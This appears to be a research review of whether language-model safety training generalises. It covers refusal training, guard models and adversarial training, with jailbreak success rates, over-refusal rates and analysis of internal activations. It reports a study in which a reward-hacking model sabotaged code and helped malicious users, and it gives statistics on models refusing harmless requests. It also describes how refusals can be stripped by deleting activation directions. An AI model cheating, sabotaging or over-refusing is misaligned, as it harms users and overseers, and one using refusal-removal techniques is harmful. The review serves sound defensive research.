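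Even this comparison is rough. Nearly all the harmless prompts were everyday questions, and Qwen3Guard-8B might block many more harmless prompts that sound like corporate security work. Young gives a margin of error of ±8.2 points for accuracy on the new prompts and acknowledges writing them in styles expected to succeed. Changing the template that told ShieldGemma-2B how to classify prompts also moved its overall accuracy between 48.6% and 69.3%, a wider range than any surplus in the table. In 11% of cases, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

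Some of the labels are debatable too. The new prompts include a request to explain, for a thesis, how ransomware encrypts files, and a question about how an organisation would detect a disinformation campaign. A guard model that allows these may be following a more permissive policy rather than failing to generalise.

It is also unclear whether the public prompts were in-distribution in the usual sense. If a developer trained a guard model on those prompts, its accuracy on them partly reflects memorization. Such contamination moves a model right on the graph but not up, which makes the model look less robust than it is and flattens the line. Young suspects contamination but says the results can't prove it, since distribution shift alone could produce the same drop.

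### Conditions for a fair measurement

Researchers can avoid most of these problems, and the most important step is to control for strictness. For a monitor, they can compare recall at a fixed false positive rate and check that rate on harmless OOD inputs as well as familiar ones. A chatbot has no threshold to adjust, but researchers can report d′ or match models on over-refusal. Suppose training raises a model's refusals of harmful translated requests from 60% to 75%, and its refusals of harmless translated requests from 5% to 12%. Its d′ falls from 1.90 to 1.85, so the model has become no better at telling the two kinds of request apart, and the 15-point gain came entirely from greater strictness.

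Researchers also have to know what is in the training data, and the simplest way is to do the training themselves. For monitors, Feng and colleagues supply a training set that leaves out several known kinds of safety failure, and allow competitors to use only that set and a pretrained model. The excluded failures are new to the monitor's safety training, although the model's pretraining data may have described some of them.

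Scores near 0% or 100% make a trend hard to detect because many models tie. In Al Hasan and Biswas's results, half of the listed models complied with none of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, so they would all sit at one end of a plot. Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks because the best model scored barely higher than the median one. Using harder in-distribution requests helps, as does repeating each request several times. A single try will usually miss the difference between a model that refuses a request 19 times out of 20 and one that always refuses it.

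The choice of baseline models matters as much as their number. Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal habits stay fairly stable within a family of models, such as Llama or Qwen, across several generations. Twenty models from six families are therefore closer to six independent observations than to twenty. Differences between families also reflect company policy about what to refuse, so a line fitted across families may not describe how extra training changes any one model. Checkpoints of a single model do show how training changes it, but the resulting line may not apply to other models, and checkpoints from one run are not independent either. Using several runs from each of a few families would be a reasonable compromise.

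Developers must not use the OOD tests in training, including to choose which version of a model to keep. Suppose a developer has twenty versions that would all refuse 60% of unfamiliar requests in the long run. If the developer tests each one on 200 such requests and keeps the best, that version will score about 66% on average. The extra 6 points are luck, but they would look like effective robustness on a graph.

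Both tests also need the same grader. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) tested 13 models on five safety benchmarks, scoring each benchmark's prompts with all five grading methods. Changing the grading method affected scores more than changing the prompts did. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models grade the same answers. The two graders' scores had a correlation of 0.990 on over-refusal but only 0.356 on harmful compliance. Most disagreements were over answers with disclaimers or indirect help. If unfamiliar requests produce more answers of that kind, a lenient grader will make a model look more robust than a strict one will. A grader that reads Zulu poorly would create a similar problem for translated requests.

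### A study that would meet them

Here is one way to meet all of these conditions, using refusal training as the example. The numbers are suggestions.

1. Start from an open model with published pretraining data and no safety training. Collect harmful requests in English, each with a safe answer, along with ordinary harmless requests. Leave out several topics, all other languages, long conversations and tool use.
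2. For the baseline, fine-tune the model on 250, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 of the harmful requests, with five random seeds for each size. Save copies during every run. This should produce models with a wide range of ID scores.
3. Repeat the runs with the method under study added, keeping the examples, seeds and amount of computation the same.
4. Write an ID test of 2,000 new harmful requests from the same source as the training data, and a test of the same size for each kind of shift. Pair every harmful request with a harmless one in the same language and style. Use one grader throughout, and have people check a sample of its decisions on every test.
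5. Use the ID test and one kind of shift to settle the details of training. Score the other shifts once, after all the training is finished.
6. For each shift, plot the baseline models' OOD scores against their ID scores on the logit or probit scale. Do this for refusals of harmful requests and again for d′. If the points follow a line, calculate each trained model's surplus over it. If they don't, compare pairs of models with equal ID scores and similar over-refusal.

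The pairs in step 4 matter most for a method that makes a model more likely to refuse any unusual request. Such a method would show a large surplus in refusals but little or none in d′. Step 3 guards against crediting a method with gains that longer ordinary training would also have produced.

Five seeds may not be enough. If repeated runs scatter by 4 points around the line, then at about the same ID score, five runs with the method and five without it can only establish a difference of about 6 points or more. Ten runs of each can establish a difference of about 4 points. Researchers should calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole runs and whole groups of related requests.

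A method that adds training data also changes which tests are out-of-distribution. If it adds requests in ten languages, a fair test uses a language that neither set of runs included in training.

The study's results would apply only to one starting model and the shifts its designers thought of. They would provide little evidence about how the finished model would withstand an attacker who studies it. Repeating the study on two or three other open models would show whether they have similar lines and surpluses above them. Outsiders cannot run it on commercial models, but the companies that make those models have the data, checkpoints and computing power to do so.

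## Refusal training

Refusal training quickly teaches a model to refuse requests like those it was trained on. In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had no safety training on 800 harmful requests paired with refusals and 2,500 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. The model then gave harmful answers to only 7.5% of new, plainly worded harmful requests. When the team disguised harmful requests with four kinds of jailbreak, it gave harmful answers to between 31.5% and 84% of them, depending on the jailbreak.

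A gap like this doesn't show whether the training produced effective robustness, since a baseline trend might predict the same gap. But research on what the training changes inside a model gives some reasons to expect narrow gains.

### What changes inside the model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Once an answer has begun with "I cannot", even a model without safety training will most likely continue with a refusal. Refusal training can therefore succeed by changing little more than the first few tokens, and Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this is largely what happens. They compared the probabilities that models with and without safety training gave to each token of a harmful answer. These probabilities differed mostly over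 the opening tokens and were much closer after that, so a safety-trained model that had started to comply tended to continue. Adding training examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal made models more resistant to several attacks.

The openings are very repetitive. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* reports that the most common five-word opening accounted for about 1% of two chat models' answers to harmless requests, but over 20% of their answers to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information".

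The researchers then trained models to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence on an unrelated subject, or a safe answer written for each request. The models learned the fixed refusal and the unrelated sentence similarly, reproducing either almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, even for harmful requests outside the training data. To do this, a model needs to learn only which requests should trigger the sentence, not why they are harmful.

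The same paper argues that further training also removes fixed refusals easily. In an experiment with Mistral 7B, a model trained on fixed refusals gave harmful answers to 24% of harmful requests, and to 87% after further training on other data. For a model trained on safe answers written for each request, the rates were 11% and 70%. On the probit scale, both rates rose by 1.8 units, so the model trained on written answers ended up safer because it had started safer. The increases were also about equal in a second experiment, with Qwen2.5, and the written answers clearly held up better only in a third. Written answers are still the better choice, but the evidence that their effect lasts longer is weaker than the raw percentages suggest.

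Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found that training a small OLMo 2 model on repetitive refusals concentrated the effects in a few directions among the model's activations. Someone with access to the weights can suppress refusals by deleting those directions. Training on refusals with more varied openings spread the effects over more directions, which could make this attack less effective.

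Fine-tuning can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests even though its activations still distinguish them from harmless ones. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) fitted simple classifiers to the activations of eight safety-trained models, then fine-tuned the models on harmless data. The original classifiers could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones at the point where the model reads the request. They did worse at the point where the model is about to start its answer, and among the versions of each model, they did worst on those that had lost the most refusals. The link between this internal distinction and refusal seems more fragile than the distinction itself. However, the study changed the models, not the requests, so it doesn't show that activations also distinguish harmful requests when they are disguised.

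### Knowledge that refusal training leaves unused

Wang, Qin and colleagues asked whether jailbreaks work because a refusal-trained model lacks the necessary safety knowledge, or because the training fails to bring that knowledge out. They sampled many answers to each jailbreak prompt and counted an attack as successful only if every answer was harmful. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger of two datasets, the success rate of jailbreaks collected from the web fell from 45.5% with a single answer to 5% with 64. On persuasive prompts, it fell from 92% to 32%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has enough safety knowledge, but that refusal training does not bring it out consistently.

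The sampling results are weaker evidence than they look. If an attack counts as successful only when no try is refused, a model that refused 5% of all requests at random would have an attack success rate of about 66% over eight tries and 4% over 64. A useful control would be to sample repeatedly on harmless requests in the same style and check whether the model refuses them just as often.

Their second method provides better evidence. The team had GPT-4o reason step by step about each harmful request, check its own reasoning, give it a safety score and base a final refusal on that score. They trained models on the reasoning together with the refusal, and compared them with models trained on refusals alone. The training sets contained either 800 or 5,000 harmful requests. Here are the attack success rates for the version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters:

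| Test | Refusals, 800 | Refusals, 5,000 | Reasoning, 800 | Reasoning, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests (ID) | 11.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks from the web | 55.0% | 70.0% | 11.0% | 4.0% |
| Cipher-style prompts | 96.5% | 94.5% | 18.5% | 0.0% |
| Past tense | 69.0% | 40.0% | 37.0% | 19.0% |
| Persuasion | 86.0% | 72.0% | 64.0% | 38.0% |

Training on more refusal examples brought the in-distribution attack success rate close to zero but had mixed effects elsewhere. The attack success rate fell by 29 points for past-tense requests and rose by 15 points for jailbreaks from the web. In the smaller model, the in-distribution rate halved, but the average over the four jailbreaks rose slightly, from 58% to 61%.

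The two middle columns compare models with similar ID scores. The model trained on 800 examples with reasoning did slightly worse on plain requests than the one trained on 5,000 refusals, but it was far safer against two of the four jailbreaks. If OOD safety simply rose with ID safety, it would have been less safe against them, so this is good evidence of effective robustness on those two. The differences on the other two, 3 and 8 points, could be chance. The published rates suggest that the past-tense test used about 100 prompts and the persuasion test only 50.

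Greater strictness could still explain part of the gain, because the helpfulness tests covered programming, mathematics and tool use but not over-refusal. The models with reasoning also generate much more text before they answer.

In a smaller experiment, a model trained only to think in steps gave harmful answers to 30% of the jailbreaks from the web, about the same as the 31.5% for a model trained only on refusals. Training it to check its reasoning as well cut this to 11%, but in one case the model described its own draft as extremely harmful, gave it the lowest possible safety score and then produced it anyway. Requiring the final answer to follow from the score cut the rate to 4.5%. As in the work on lost refusals, the weakness was that the model could recognise harm without acting on it.

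### Reasoning, preferences and over-refusal

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) provides the missing test of over-refusal. It trained three models that had no prior safety training, using three methods: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning with added reasoning about whether each request was harmful, and ORPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The first two methods used the same 20,000 prompts, while ORPO used about 11,000 pairs from an overlapping source.

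The table shows the attack success rate on 2,000 disguised harmful requests and the over-refusal rate on the 250 XSTest prompts that sound alarming but are safe to answer. The last column is a new calculation of d′, which measures how well a model separates harmful from harmless requests. This calculation counts every answer that was not unsafe as a refusal.

| Model | Training | Attack success | Over-refusal | d′ |
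|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 55.5% | 6.0% | 1.4 |
| | Ordinary | 47.8% | 59.6% | −0.2 |
| | With reasoning | 45.3% | 42.8% | 0.3 |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 34.4% | 1.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 59.1% | 0.4% | 2.4 |
| | Ordinary | 44.2% | 36.0% | 0.5 |
| | With reasoning | 38.6% | 0.8% | 2.7 |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 31.6% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 51.2% | 17.2% | 0.9 |
| | Ordinary | 35.3% | 62.4% | 0.1 |
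| | With reasoning | 36.6% | 24.0% | 1.0 |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 32.0% | 1.4 |

Ordinary refusal training made all three models safer against the disguised requests, but it increased over-refusal so much that d′ fell in each. The Llama model refused a larger share of the harmless prompts than it handled safely among the disguised harmful ones. A model that reacts to alarming words would behave this way, since XSTest contains many such words and jailbreaks tend to hide them. The untrained models are an unreliable baseline, though, because they often write poor answers, which can count as safe without any refusal.

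The comparisons among trained models are more reliable. For Qwen, adding reasoning cut over-refusal from 62.4% to 24%, with about the same attack success as ordinary training. ORPO did best for Llama and Qwen, while reasoning did best for Gemma, but only by two refusals out of 250. Nguyen and colleagues cite another study that found ORPO the worst of several methods at generalising safely, so ORPO's results here may not hold more widely.

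Models trained with reasoning also represented refusal differently. In Llama and Qwen, the signal separating harmful from harmless prompts grew gradually through the layers, whereas with the other two methods it peaked in the later middle layers and then declined. No method combined all three of widely distributed refusal, little loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits could correct.

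The study has no separate in-distribution score, so it can't be used to calculate effective robustness. It does show that the training method affects more than how strict a model is, even when the training data is similar.

### Refusals spread to similar prompts

If a model learns which prompts should trigger a refusal, it should also refuse prompts that resemble its training examples. Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Evaluation Game* by fine-tuning Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on 47 jailbreak prompts and testing them on 2,999 others. For each test prompt, they measured the distance to the nearest training prompt in the model's own embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent text, and then sampled ten answers.

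In all three models, the refusal rate depended strongly on that distance, and the researchers conclude that the training generalised only locally. Over-refusal can't explain the pattern, because the models refused at most one in thirty harmless requests. However, the main analysis fits the refusal rate after training rather than the increase from training, so it would include any link with distance that existed before training. A developer would also use far more than 47 prompts, which would leave fewer requests far from every example.

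The paper models this as a game between an evaluator who finds jailbreaks and a developer who trains against each one. Training on an example protects the model within a distance ε of it. In the simplest version, the evaluator has five jailbreaks spaced evenly around a circle of length 1, and the developer can create one extra example per round by shifting an old one a third of the way round. If ε is below 1/15, the shifted examples are never close enough to another jailbreak to block it, and all five succeed once. If ε is slightly above 1/15, only three do. In both cases, the model gets a perfect score when the old jailbreaks are re-run afterwards, so the score can't be used to tell a general fix from five separate patches.

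Refusal training also makes models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video. A model trained to refuse it also learns to associate refusal with the harmless phrases "can you help me" and "create a video". The researchers removed the harmful part of each training request and tested a Llama 3 model on what was left. The model refused 4% of these remainders before training and 71% after training on a mixture of refusals and ordinary answers. Rewriting the remainders to be less and less like the originals lowered the rate in steps to 45%.

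Poor robustness and over-refusal may therefore have a common cause. If a model refuses requests based on how closely they resemble those it was trained to refuse, it will answer harmful requests that don't resemble them and refuse harmless ones that do.

Xue and colleagues used the harmless remainders as training data to counter this. The Llama model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems when the training mixture included about 22,000 general-purpose harmless examples, but 1% when it instead included 248 examples made from the remainders. Harmful answers rose slightly, from 0–1.4% on three tests to 2–8%. The harmless examples in refusal training evidently need to resemble the harmful ones.

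### Training on political refusals

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) report what looks like a striking case of effective robustness. They wanted a model that refuses to write propaganda or targeted political persuasion but still answers factual questions about politics. A tutoring service might want such a policy, although other services wouldn't.

The researchers started with Qwen3-8B, which already had some general safety training, and about 40,000 harmful political prompts. To get refusals in the model's own style, they instructed it to refuse each prompt, checked the response with a guard model, and trained on the prompt and refusal without the instruction. One attempt failed to produce an acceptable refusal for 19.9% of the prompts. Dropping those would probably have removed many of the hardest cases, so they retried with firmer instructions until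 only 0.2% still lacked an acceptable refusal.

After four epochs of training on these refusals, the model refused 85% of new political prompts from the same source, up from 9%. It also became much safer on subjects that were not in the training data. Averaged over three collections of general harmful requests, the share of unsafe answers fell from 26% to 0.14%. But over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%.

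The team trained other versions of the model on harmless examples too, so OOD results can be compared at similar ID scores. All rows except the first show results from the twelfth epoch, and d′ was again calculated for this report.

| Training data | Political refusals (ID) | Unsafe answers on other harms | Over-refusal | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 26.3% | 2.0% | 2.7 |
| Refusals only | 83.6% | 0.2% | 70.0% | 2.3 |
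| Refusals and general answers | 79.5% | 18.5% | 13.2% | 2.0 |
| The same, plus harmless political questions | 82.8% | 18.2% | 13.2% | 2.0 |
| Refusals and the model's own general answers | 76.0% | 20.6% | 3.0% | 2.7 |

The refusals-only model and the one with added political questions have almost the same ID score, but the refusals-only model's rate of unsafe answers on other harms is 18 points lower. By the formula alone, that is a large surplus, but it disappears after accounting for over-refusal, because the refusals-only model refused far more of everything. None of the trained versions has a higher d′ than the original model, so there is no sign that training on political refusals made the model better at recognising other kinds of harm.

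Small differences in d′ mean little here. The original model's over-refusal rate comes from 5 refusals out of 250, and repeating a run with a different random seed changed over-refusal by up to 8 points. The versions also differ in how the team replaced missing refusals. But these problems are too small to hide a gain as large as the unsafe-answer rate seemed to show.

A high in-distribution score is also a poor guide to how safely a model handles other harmful requests, unless its rate of unsafe answers before training is known. After the same training on refusals and general answers, Qwen refused 79.5% of the political prompts and a version of DeepSeek-R1 refused 79.2%. On the other harmful requests, Qwen's rate of unsafe answers fell from 26.3% to 18.5%, while the DeepSeek-R1 version's fell from 58.3% to 45.5%.

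The most useful training data came in pairs of prompts on the same subject. One might ask what role the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, and the other might ask for a text condemning the force as malicious. Adding about 5,000 of the harmless prompts to one version cut refusals of new harmless prompts from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of their harmful partners fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. The d′ on these pairs rose from 1.8 to 2.9, so the model did get better at telling them apart. But the test pairs came from an earlier version of the same generator, which made them close to in-distribution. The gain didn't extend to XSTest, where the table shows that adding harmless political questions left over-refusal at 13.2%.

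Training on many kinds of harmful requests seems to improve the model's judgement in a way that training on political refusals did not. López-Ávila and colleagues compare their results with ThinkSafe, a method that trains the same model on this broader range of requests. Its published results average 5.6% unsafe answers on the same three collections, with only 1.2% over-refusal, for a d′ of about 3.8. However, the test conditions may have differed, and the test requests were more familiar to the ThinkSafe model.

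### From chat to actions

Safety training on conversations can fail to carry over to tool use. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model at Anthropic information about how to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating could earn a high score. The model cheated, and in tests it also began to sabotage code and cooperate with malicious users. The team then applied reinforcement learning for safety on ordinary chat-like prompts. Afterwards the model behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where it works through tools.

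If chat scores normally predict behaviour in agentic tasks, this model fell below the trend. The experiment had no baseline of ordinary models to confirm that, and the researchers created the problem deliberately, so it shows that such a gap can occur but not how often. Safety training on more varied situations was one of the remedies that worked. That fits the image research, in which varied data helped more than larger amounts of the same data, but more varied training also brings agentic tests closer to the training distribution.

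### Judging the answer instead of the request

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI developed safe-completion training, which scores the model's answer instead of teaching the model to judge the user's apparent intent. Disguising a request should therefore help an attacker less if the answer would contain the same dangerous details. The method also suits dual-use subjects such as biology, where a general explanation may be fine but detailed instructions are not.

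Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, with the refusal-trained o3. They also ran controlled experiments, which are better evidence because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways. Safe-completion training made the models more helpful and safer, especially on dual-use requests. When the models did fail, their answers were less harmful, which an attack success rate would not measure.

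Greater strictness probably doesn't explain these gains, since it would have made the models less helpful. It is harder to tell whether the gains amount to effective robustness, because that requires out-of-distribution scores for refusal-trained and safe-completion models with equal in-distribution scores, which are not available.

### Are the representations at fault?

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, argue that poor generalisation from safety training only partly explains why jailbreaks work. They also blame a deeper flaw in how models represent text in context. They tested 20 open models on 10,329 jailbreak prompts, with ten answers to each. They measured how similar two models were by checking whether both placed the same harmless prompts close together in their activations. The more similar two models were, the better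 a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair of very similar models had poor transfer.

Similar models often come from one developer and share safety training, which alone could explain the correlation. Angell and colleagues therefore trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests only. The two models' representations became more alike, and jailbreaks written for the imitator worked better on the original. The imitator's training included none of the original's refusals, so shared safety data can't explain this result.

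The experiment makes a good case that representations matter, but it doesn't rule out poor generalisation, because the first may cause the second. Wang, Qin and colleagues use a standard bound from learning theory to make this connection:

error on unfamiliar data ≤ error on training data + distance between the two in the model's representations + a constant.

Refusal training reduces the first term on the right. When the researchers plotted the activations of a refusal-trained model, plain harmful requests were well separated from harmless ones, but jailbreak prompts were mixed in with the harmless ones, so the second term stayed large. After training with reasoning, almost all the jailbreaks were separate from the harmless requests. The original model's representations therefore don't determine the outcome, at least for the jailbreaks in that study. If Angell and colleagues are right about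 the flaw, training on more refusals of a familiar kind will mostly move a model along the trend, and rising above it will take training that changes how the model represents disguised requests.

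## Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses harmful requests that have been altered to make the model fail, rather than the unaltered requests used in refusal training. Adversarially trained image models became robust to small changes in pixels but rarely to other shifts. For language models too, the main uncertainty is how far the protection extends beyond the kind of change used in training.

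### One training step

Adversarial training aims to minimise the average of max L(θ; x + δ, y), the model's error under the worst permitted change δ to each example.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, apply this to three pieces of text: a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer ŷ. One step of training goes like this:

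1. Hold the model's weights fixed and start with no change to the request, so δ = 0.
2. Calculate which small adjustment to δ would most raise the probability of the harmful answer, and make it. If δ has outgrown a size limit, shrink it back. Repeat this about ten times.
3. Hold δ fixed and adjust the weights, so that the changed request makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
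4. In the same update, penalise the model for changing its behaviour on harmless text.

The weight update therefore reduces

log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y | x + δ) + λ × D,

where p is the probability the model gives to an answer, D is the penalty and λ sets its strength. D is often the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model and the new one on harmless text, which is zero if both give every next word the same probability. Ordinary training on harmless conversations can do the same job. Without some such term, models can learn to refuse everything.

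An invented example shows why adversarial training might help with unfamiliar requests. A model scores each request on two signs of harm, suspicious wording and dangerous content, and refuses if their weighted sum is clearly above zero. Both signs equal 1 in every harmful training request. A weight of 3 on wording and 0 on content gives these requests a sum of 3, and so do weights of 1.5 on each, so ordinary training on them doesn't favour either pair. But changing the two scores by a total distance of 1 can lower the sum by √(3² + 0²) = 3 with the uneven weights, and by only √(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.1 with the even ones. Adversarial training therefore favours the even weights. With those, a dangerous request in innocent wording still gets a sum of 1.5 and is refused, whereas with the uneven weights it gets 0 and is not.

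The search seems to matter in practice. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran the same fine-tuning on a Gemma model without the search, the model became no more robust.

### Changing text, embeddings or activations

The main methods differ in where they apply the perturbation δ. R2D2, introduced with HarmBench, changes the text by searching for a string to add to the prompt. Because text can change only in whole tokens, the search must try many candidates.

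Xhonneux and colleagues avoid this with continuous adversarial training (CAT), which changes each token's embedding instead. Embeddings are numbers that can shift by any amount, so the search is much faster, but a shifted embedding usually matches no real word. On one graphics processor, a weight update took 3.2 seconds with CAT and 1,568 seconds with R2D2.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs activations deeper in the network. Deeper layers represent more abstract features, so researchers hope that one perturbation there can stand in for many different wordings. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturb four layers at once, with a separate limit on the size of each perturbation. Settings vary between papers. The version in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026)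 uses 16 search steps followed by four weight updates.

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), introduced in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025), does not need to search for attacks. It uses a direction called the refusal feature, which is the model's average activation over harmful requests minus its average over harmless ones. Four kinds of jailbreak moved activations against this direction, and most of them stopped working when the researchers restored it. ReFAT therefore removes the direction from the model's activations on some harmful requests during training, so that the model has to learn to refuse without it. The direction shifts as the weights change, so ReFAT recalculates it every four training steps.

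Yu and colleagues compare the cost of processing one training example:

| Method | What it changes | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| R2D2 | Text | 2,566 | 6 |
| CAT | Embeddings | 11 | 11 |
| LAT | Activations | 11 | 11 |
| ReFAT | One direction in the activations | 1.5 | 1 |

*MixAT* (2025) combines changes to text with changes to embeddings, and *Steering Beyond the Support* simulates the activations of a jailbroken model without using jailbreak examples.

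### Comparisons with refusal training

Most studies report only relative robustness, as the fall in attack success from the starting model. Few provide a baseline trend or a second model with the same ID score, but Yu and colleagues do have a close match for Gemma-7B. They trained one copy with ordinary refusal training and another with ReFAT, on the same data. These are the shares of requests that got harmful answers, with the share of XSTest's harmless prompts answered in the last row:

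| Test | Original | Refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 28.7% | 5.1% | 5.2% |
| Optimised text added to the prompt | 61.4% | 54.7% | 11.6% |
| Rewriting by another model | 38.4% | 29.5% | 8.8% |
| Prompts evolved by a genetic algorithm | 13.0% | 11.8% | 6.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 26.2% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Harmless prompts answered | 89.2% | 88.4% | 88.7% |

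The two trained copies are equally safe on plain requests and answer about as many harmless prompts, but ReFAT cut the success of optimised attacks by a further 43 points. This is some of the best evidence that a safety method can produce effective robustness. However, ReFAT made no difference to jailbreaks written by people. The optimised attacks also work largely by suppressing the refusal feature, which ReFAT removes in training, so they were more familiar to the ReFAT model than they appear. The training data also included 150 XSTest prompts, so over-refusal could be worse on other harmless requests.

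ReFAT's remaining failures fit this reading. Yu and colleagues found that successful attacks on a ReFAT model often made it switch to another language or colloquial English. They suggest calculating the refusal feature from more varied text.

Sheshadri and colleagues offer a second comparison, using Llama 3. Refusal training alone reduced harmful answers to plain requests to zero, as did refusal training combined with embedding changes and LAT. When another model rewrote the requests, attacks succeeded 8.9% of the time against the original model, 14.3% after refusal training and 3.3% after the combined method, so refusal training alone made this attack more successful. Both trained models answered nearly all harmless requests written in a similar style. Two models can therefore score perfectly on plain requests and still differ on rewritten ones. However, the researchers estimate that their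 grader sometimes counted more false successes than real ones.

Xhonneux and colleagues come closest to measuring a trend. Across versions of a Gemma model, loss under embedding attacks correlated at 0.99 with loss under text attacks. The published p-value of 0.0075 implies that this correlation is based on only four models. All four had adversarial training, so the trend cannot serve as a baseline for models without it.

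### How far the protection reaches

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether adversarial training protects classifiers from attacks they weren't trained on. They trained classifiers of up to 12 billion parameters, mostly on simple tasks such as spotting spam, against optimised text placed at the end of the input. The classifiers also resisted a weaker attack at the same position, in proportion to how well they resisted the original one. When the attack text sat 90% of the way through the input, large classifiers kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the text came at the start, classifiers of all sizes lacked reliable protection.

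Plain rewording can have a similar effect. Xhonneux and colleagues found that their own models and one trained with R2D2 often refused requests phrased as commands but answered them when phrased as polite questions, whether or not the requests were harmful. The training requests were mostly commands, so the models had apparently learned to treat a command as a sign of harm. In the invented example, suppose "is a command" is added as a third sign with a value of 1, and all three weights are 1. A change of length 1 could then lower the sum by only 1.7, so adversarial training would favour these weights even though the third sign has nothing to do with harm.

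In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) explain such failures using two averages of ℓ(x, y; θ), the worst loss that any permitted change can cause on one example. The *population robust risk* is the average over all the prompts and answers that occur in real language. Developers cannot calculate this, so they minimise the *empirical robust risk*, the average over their training set.

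Adversarial training can fail in two ways. The search may miss the most damaging change to a training prompt, which is an optimisation error, or the training prompts may leave out whole kinds of real prompt, which is an approximation error. Most research has focused on improving the search. But a better search around an English command in the present tense still explores only changes to that command. A model can fail on a past-tense or translated version, which is an ordinary sentence elsewhere in the distribution, even if no one has optimised an attack.

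Giving more weight to hard examples doesn't add missing kinds of prompts to the training set either. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) weight each training example in proportion to exp(ℓ/t), where ℓ is the example's loss and a smaller t puts more emphasis on the hardest examples. With t = 1, an example with a loss of 3 counts about seven times as much as one with a loss of 1. In one comparison on Mistral-7B, this cut average attack success from 44% to 21% without any new prompts. But the tests used 40 requests from HarmBench, so they show little about kinds of prompts missing from the training set. One Llama 3 version reached zero attack success but answered only 26 of 40 simple harmless requests.

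### Distributional adversarial training

Hu and colleagues try to reduce the approximation error by generating more varied prompts. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage instead of only continuing it. Given a harmful answer, the model writes prompts that might have led to it. They generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours in HarmBench and, for each behaviour, kept the 16 that worked best against the model they were training. They then ran CAT on these 1,600 prompts, with a KL penalty on harmless conversations.

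They also prove a bound on the approximation error. Suppose that ℓ always lies between −M and M. Suppose also that, averaged over harmful answers, the *total variation distance* between the generator's prompts and real ones is at most ε. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of prompts. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Then

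|population robust risk − risk on generated prompts| ≤ 2Mε.

The proof starts with one harmful answer. Let P(x) be the probability of prompt x in real language, and Q(x) its probability from the generator. The difference in average loss is the sum of ℓ × (P(x) − Q(x)) over all prompts. The absolute value of this difference is at most M times the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)|, and that sum is twice the total variation distance. Averaging over harmful answers gives the bound.

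If M is 5 and ε is 0.1, the two risks differ by at most 1, out of a possible 10. However, Hu and colleagues assume that ε is small but do not measure it. If half of the real prompts were in languages the generator never uses, ε would be at least 0.5 and the risks could differ by 5. The bound also assumes a representative range of harmful answers, whereas DAT takes its answers from 100 known behaviours. Finally, the bound applies to everything the generator writes, not to the 16 most effective prompts out of 1,000.

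That selection appears to help. At equal compliance with harmless requests, training on the 16 best prompts per behaviour blocked 78% of generated attacks, compared with 39% for the 16 worst. Increasing the number of prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of these attacks from 54% to 22%. Training on more of these prompts therefore helps against attacks of the same kind, as the theory predicts.

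The main results come from 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench, a different collection. All figures are percentages. An attack counts as successful if any of its attempts works, and even the plain requests got 1,000 attempts each.

| Model and training | Plain | Optimised text | Rewriting by a model | Random character changes | Generated prompts | Any attack | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
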